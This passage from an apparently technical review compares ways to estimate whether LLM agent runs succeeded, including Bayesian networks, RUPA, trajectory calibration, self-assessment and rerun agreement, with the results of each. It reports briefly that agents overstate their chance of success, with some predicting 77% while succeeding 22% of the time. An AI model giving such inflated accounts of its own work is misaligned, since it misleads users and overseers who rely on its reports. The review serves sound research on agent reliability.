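| Questions and model | AUROC, generator | AUROC, network | Calibration error, generator | Calibration error, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.588 | 0.559 | 0.370 | 0.481 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.621 | 0.608 | 0.423 | 0.494 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.250 | 0.138 |
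| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.112 |

On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's signals had below-chance AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48, so including them made the ranking worse. On HotpotQA, the network ranked answers slightly better than the generator alone, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance with 200 questions. The network's calibration was much better on HotpotQA, probably because its estimates were low and the models often failed. On StrategyQA, the models succeeded more often, so similarly low estimates were badly wrong.

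Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, applied a similar design to insurance-risk modelling, with agents that prepare data, build a model, review it and explain it. They first used validation runs to convert each agent's token probabilities into a chance of success. In one example, most stages had a confidence of about 80%, and the whole workflow had a confidence of 55%.

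This network also behaves much like the product rule. Across its three language models, average workflow confidence was 0.73, 0.55 and 0.60. Multiplying the average confidences of the modelling, reviewing and explanation agents gives 0.73, 0.57 and 0.59. Llama 3.1 had the lowest workflow confidence, 0.55, but the highest success rate, with nine of ten runs succeeding. When Custers and Aslansefat introduced errors into the data, average workflow confidence changed by less than 0.02 for every model. The network could only combine the agents' confidences, and these barely reflected the corrupted data.

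Both networks also leave out loops. If a reviewer sends work back, only the final accepted version counts, so a stage that needed several attempts looks the same as one that succeeded on the first try.

Donaldson and colleagues propose replacing the strict rule with a *noisy gate*, in which a failed stage ruins the answer only some of the time. Suppose the planner's confidence is 0.7 and the other two stages have confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, so the product is 0.50. If a planning failure ruins the answer only 30% of the time, the planner's factor becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 and the product rises to 0.66. The 30% would have to be learned from past runs, as would the tables in the document example, which require runs with a label for each stage. The networks tested so far avoid most of this labelling by assuming that every stage is essential, so the accuracy of the probability they output depends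 on that assumption and on the stage confidences.

### Links between distant steps

An agent without a fixed pipeline has no diagram to draw in advance, and a step may depend on something that happened long before it. RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), the method proposed in *From Sequence to Structure*, builds a diagram for each run as it happens. Each message, tool call and result becomes a point, and RUPA links the current step to related points among the last five. It uses simple signs to detect a relation:

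| Relation to the earlier point | Sign | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Very similar text or tool call | 0.95 |
| Feedback | An error, a timeout or an empty result | 0.85 |
| Latest | The most recent message or tool result | 0.75 |
| Progression | Words such as "next" or "verify" | 0.65 |
| Parallel | Words such as "instead" or "alternative" | 0.45 |
| Sequential | The immediately preceding step | 0.35 |

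A seventh relation, goal alignment, adds risk when a step's text is unlike the original task. The weight of a link is its strength times a coefficient for the type of relation, reduced by a fifth for each further step back. RUPA sets the coefficients from unlabelled runs and gives larger ones to relations whose strength varies more. This avoids labelling, but a relation's strength can vary a lot without having anything to do with failure.

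In the flight change, suppose the search has a risk score of 0.8 and the two steps before it have 0.2 each. The choice of flight has a score of only 0.1 of its own. RUPA links it to the search as the latest result, with a weight of 0.75, and to the first step by progression, with a weight of 0.65 × 0.8² = 0.42. If the coefficients are 1 and we leave out goal alignment, the calculation is:

1. The weighted average of the linked scores is (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2) / (0.75 + 0.42) = 0.59.
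2. A second average covers all earlier steps, with more weight on recent ones, and comes to 0.46.
3. The inherited risk is 0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.55.
4. Adding the step's own 0.1 gives a score of 0.65.

The choice of flight therefore gets a high score even though the agent was confident in it. SAUP's weights would rarely produce this result. But RUPA's signs show only that two steps look related. If the agent had been confident in the wrong airport, the search would have had a low score, leaving little risk to pass on.

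The method adds each step's own score to an average of earlier totals, so scores can also keep rising as a run gets longer. The risk score therefore has no fixed upper limit and isn't a probability. The paper doesn't compare it with a baseline that uses only run length.

RUPA's AUROC averaged 0.71 over the six models in the paper, compared with 0.67 for both SAUP and TRACER. Its lead over the best alternative for each model ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. RUPA did not always score highest, although the paper describes it as best on every benchmark. On τ²-bench with GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 0.58 and UProp scored 0.72. On Terminal-Bench 2 with the same model, RUPA scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

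The detected links seem to contribute a little. With MiniMax-M2.7, the full method scored 0.718. Replacing the detected links with random ones lowered the score to 0.681, about the same as removing the diagram (0.678). The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

RUPA can also guide an agent's choices during a run. At each step, the agent generated several possible actions and took the one with the lowest risk score. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-27B completed 21.3% of tasks this way, compared with 14.1% when it chose by entropy and 10.5% when it chose at random. On GAIA the gain was smaller, from 26.1% with random choices to 29.7%. The candidate actions share the same task and step number, so task difficulty and run length do not explain the differences in their risk scores.

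## Is it better to judge the whole run than to combine its steps?

The methods so far start with a confidence value for each step, so they need a rule for combining the values or a model of how errors spread. Three alternatives avoid this: training a small model to predict a run's outcome from a summary of all its confidences, asking the agent once whether the finished run succeeded, or running the task several times and checking whether the results agree.

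### Learning the combination from past runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, propose a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It takes the probabilities of the tokens that the agent wrote at each step and reduces the whole run to 48 numbers in four groups:

| Group | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes between steps, including the largest rise and fall |
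| Position | 14 | Confidence and its variability at the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | How much token confidences vary within steps, and whether this differs between steps |
| Structure | 5 | The number of steps and the number of tokens in them |

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of success. Suppose the constant is −1 and there are only two features: the last step's confidence, with a weight of 3, and the largest fall in confidence, with a weight of −4. In the flight change, the last confidence is 0.95 and the largest fall is 0.30, from the fare rules to the search. The total is −1 + 2.85 − 1.20 = 0.65, which converts to a probability of 0.66. If the largest fall were only 0.05, the probability would be 0.84.

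The weights come from past runs with known outcomes, so nobody has to label individual steps or specify how errors depend on one another. One version of the method keeps all 48 features. The other drops features that contribute little, keeping an average of 5 to 23 depending on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because runs with known outcomes are scarce. With 100 to 400 labelled runs of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its error was lower and steadier than that of five more complex models.

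### Results on eight benchmarks

The benchmarks were HotpotQA, StrategyQA, GAIA and SimpleQA, along with four tests of harder reasoning: MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each had 500 runs, except GPQA with 448 and GAIA with 165. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each final answer was right and agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample.

The baselines were the agent's stated confidence and the average token probability over either the last step or the whole run. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two token-based baselines after temperature scaling. The table compares the best baseline on each measure with the calibrator that drops weak features.

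| Questions | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, best baseline | Calibration error, calibrator | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.433 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The calibrator ranked runs better than the baselines, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. Its large gain in calibration on HLE probably comes from the baselines' use of temperature scaling, which normally multiplies the log-odds of a confidence by a constant and so cannot move it from above 0.5 to below. The baselines' errors imply that the agent succeeded on only about a tenth of the HLE questions, so no temperature could have brought a score above 0.5 close to the actual success rate. The calibrator can give nearly every run a value near 0.1 because it has a constant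 term. Its Brier score was 0.090, about what a forecast of 0.1 for every run would have scored. Platt scaling, which also has a constant term, would have been a fairer baseline.

### What the features measure

The most useful features mostly described the first and last steps on GPQA, but were spread more evenly across the groups on SimpleQA.

Some features measure something other than confidence. One divides each token's confidence by the total for the step and takes the entropy of the resulting shares. If ten tokens all have a confidence of 0.5, each share is 0.1 and the entropy is 2.30. The entropy is the same if all ten have a confidence of 0.99, but it rises to 4.61 for a hundred equally confident tokens. The feature therefore depends mainly on the length of the step. Its average over a run ranked among the five most important features more often than any other feature did.

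Much of the predictive signal comes from a run's length. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, the five structure features alone reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Pooling inflates both figures, because the calibrator can score better by identifying which benchmark a run came from. When they evaluated each benchmark separately, using a version of the calibrator that drops weak features, the AUROC averaged 0.72.

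### Does a calibrator carry over to new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues also trained calibrators on one benchmark and tested them on others without retraining. The table compares these with calibrators trained on the same benchmark they were tested on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error, transferred | Calibration error, trained on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
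| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

In the last row, the ranking carried over completely from MMLU-Pro to HLE, but the probabilities did not. The paper attributes this to different patterns of reasoning in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A simpler explanation is that the agent usually succeeded on MMLU-Pro and usually failed on HLE, so the calibrator predicted far too many successes on HLE. If so, a modest number of labelled HLE runs might be enough to correct the calibrator's constant term.

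They also trained a general calibrator on the other seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. However, the calibrator trained on GAIA had a better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). A constant forecast of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, which is hardly worse than the general calibrator's, so the general calibrator is little use for deciding which GAIA runs to trust. Like SAUP, every version of the method needs token probabilities.

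### Reading the shape of a trace

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, proposes describing how confidence changes during a run with rules in temporal logic, which state what must hold at every step or at some step. For example, one rule is that confidence never falls by more than 0.25 from one step to the next. Mao illustrates this rule with two seven-step runs that use tools. In the successful run, confidence stayed between 0.88 and 0.97. In the failed run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.61 at step 4 and then recovered. The average was still 0.88, but the fall broke the rule. The minimum confidence would also have singled out the failed run, and two runs are too few to show how often such a fall precedes failure.

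Mao has tested the rules only on single chains of reasoning, where the method had the best or second-best calibration error in 10 of 12 settings. Mao proposes tests on tool-using agents, with a separate label for each kind of action, but has not yet run them. In a pilot on 2,420 ALFWorld runs, Mao detected failures from the sequence of actions alone, without confidences, with an AUROC of 0.88. A baseline that counted how often each kind of step occurred reached 0.86.

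Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, track how abstract the agent's reasoning is instead of how confident it is. A language model compares pairs of passages and picks the more abstract one, and a ranking model converts these choices into a score for each passage. A classifier predicts failure from the shape of the curve these scores form. Its AUROC was 0.89 for the coding agent SWE-agent.

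The classifier also helped on science Olympiad questions, which DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted five times each. Using it to discard weak attempts raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. Always choosing a correct attempt when one existed would have given about 83%. The classifier's score beat a length-only baseline no matter how many attempts were discarded. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin also report negative results on GPQA-Diamond and on reasoning written by Qwen3-30B, so the signal doesn't work for every model and task.

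### Asking once, at the end

The alternative that takes the least computation is to show the model its finished run and ask whether it succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan did this in two ways in their comparison on customer-service and function-calling tasks. The first was P(True), the probability that the model gives to the reply "TRUE". The second asked the model for a yes-or-no guess and the probability that the guess was right, so a "No" with probability 0.8 became a confidence of 0.2 that the run had succeeded. The model saw the conversation up to the agent's last action, along with the company's rules and the available tools, but not the customer's hidden instructions.

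Across the five models, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the function-calling tasks but 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66, so a model that does a task well may still be a poor judge of its own attempts. Calibration error also varied, from 0.05 to 0.56 across models and tasks.

Judging the whole run fails when the record contains no sign of the error. If the agent searched the wrong airport and the traveller never mentioned the right one, a reviewer reading the conversation will see a completed booking and a satisfied customer.

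Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. All their results showed overconfidence, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the differences were not always significant. This is surprising because the reviewer has more information. Perhaps a fluent record of finished work makes a reviewer less critical. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. For the flight change, that would mean asking why the traveller might have the wrong ticket.

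### Running the task again

If several attempts at a task reach the same result, that result may be more likely to be right. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times with some randomness in the model's choices and compared each new run with the original. They used four measures of agreement between actions:

- whether the first action is of the same type;
- how much the sets of action types overlap;
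- how similar the frequencies of the action types are;
- how many changes would turn one sequence of action types into the other.

Suppose the original run looked up the booking, read the fare rules, searched for flights and changed the booking, while a rerun asked the traveller a question instead of reading the rules. The two runs used five action types between them and shared three, so their overlap is 0.6. These measures ignore the details of each call, so a rerun that used the same tools but searched a different airport would count as agreeing perfectly with the original.

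To catch such differences, they also had a small Gemini model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. They checked 1,365 of its judgments against the final state of the benchmark's database. Of the pairs it labeled equivalent, 88% were, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs. Another measure, which compared only the final messages, did worst on average, perhaps because an agent's final message may not reflect what it did.

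On the customer-service tasks, the average AUROC of the judged agreement increased from 0.63 with one rerun to 0.68 with three, and it was still rising.

Agreement between attempts is an unreliable sign of success when an agent makes the same mistake every time. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts on 31 of the 50 airline tasks, and the overlap of action types had an AUROC of only 0.22. More reruns do not solve this problem, and they made the ranking worse for this model.

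The judge's results show why failed runs can rank above successful ones. Across the customer-service tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs where only one succeeded, and 40% of pairs where both failed. Suppose reruns succeed with probability s, whether or not the original run did. The expected agreement is then 0.95s + 0.22(1 − s) for a successful run and 0.22s + 0.40(1 − s) for a failed one, so the failed run scores higher when s is below about 0.20. GPT-4o-mini completed 11% of the telecom tasks, and there the judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34. The threshold is only approximate, because an agent that has solved a task once is more likely to solve it again.

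### Accuracy and cost

Bouchard and Chauhan took the best score from each family for every pair of model and task set, then averaged the AUROCs of these scores. The table also lists the number of scores in each family and the extra work per task.

| Family | Scores to choose from | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.628 |
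| Self-assessment | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.691 |
| Agreement of actions | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.705 |
| Agreement of final messages | 1 | 3 | 6, to a small model | 0.603 |
| Agreement of outcomes, as judged | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.686 |

The averages favour families with more scores, because the best score was picked after seeing the outcomes and a larger family has more chances to do well by luck. If the AUROCs have a standard error of 0.05, the best of 12 unrelated and useless scores would average about 0.58, the best of four 0.55 and the best of two 0.53. Related scores would gain less, but the 0.628 for token probabilities is still higher than someone would get by choosing a score in advance.

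Using one fixed score for all 20 pairs changes the order. Judged agreement stays at 0.69 because it is the only score in its family, while the overlap of action types averages 0.66 and P(True) averages 0.64. On the 15 customer-service pairs, judged agreement averages 0.68, action-type overlap 0.64 and P(True) 0.59, while the number of turns scored 0.66. Bouchard and Chauhan did not combine the turn count with the other scores, so their results don't show whether self-assessment or agreement adds anything to it.

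Almost all the cost of agreement comes from the reruns. For the five-step flight change, three reruns would take about 15 more agent steps, while the judge costs about $0.002 per task. Self-assessment takes one extra call. Like UProp's sampled runs, reruns are not possible on the airline's live system, and they would make the traveller repeat the conversation. In the experiment, a simulated customer took part in every rerun, so the scores also reflect variation in the customer's replies. Reruns are more practical for evaluating an agent in a test environment, where people often run each task several times anyway.

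### The case for step confidences

Step confidences are available while the agent is still working and can point to the faulty step. They often need no reruns, but neither do self-assessment and the fitted calibrator, so this is an advantage only over measuring agreement between runs. Some stepwise methods, such as UProp, need many extra model calls.

A warning during the run is more valuable than a judgment after it, but few experiments have tested early warnings. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only finished runs. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator also needs the whole run, although they suggest a version for unfinished ones. They offer a proof that the best possible forecast can only improve as the run goes on. But the proof assumes that the features at each step contain all the information in the earlier features, and the calibrator's 48 features don't meet this condition. For example, the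 last step's values replace those of the step before. Even if the condition held, the proof would not show that a calibrator fitted to a few hundred partial runs gives useful warnings.

The evidence from unfinished runs is mixed. The running product that Lin and colleagues tested ranked runs better than the step number only on HotpotQA, whereas choosing actions by risk score in *From Sequence to Structure* helped one model complete more tasks. But Hathidara's trained model forecasts the outcome of the whole task at every step, so the need for early warnings does not by itself justify combining step confidences.

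Bouchard and Chauhan also tried a form of agreement that an agent could use during a real run. At each of 647 decision points in GPT-4o-mini's airline runs, they held the conversation fixed and sampled the next action five times without carrying it out. Agreement between these samples and the action taken had an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with 0.65 for the judged agreement between full runs. With only 12 successes among the 50 tasks, this difference could easily be due to chance.

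Evidence that step confidences can locate an error is even weaker. On ALFWorld, both models' confidence was still high when they took their first backward step, so a monitor that flags the least confident step would probably have flagged a different one. Bouchard and Chauhan call for experiments with labelled steps and for tests of whether acting on the scores during a run improves its outcome. A direct test would compare the step each method flags with the one a labeller marks as faulty. Researchers could then restart the agent from the flagged step, let it ask a question or try another action, and count how many failed runs now succeed and how many successful runs now fail.
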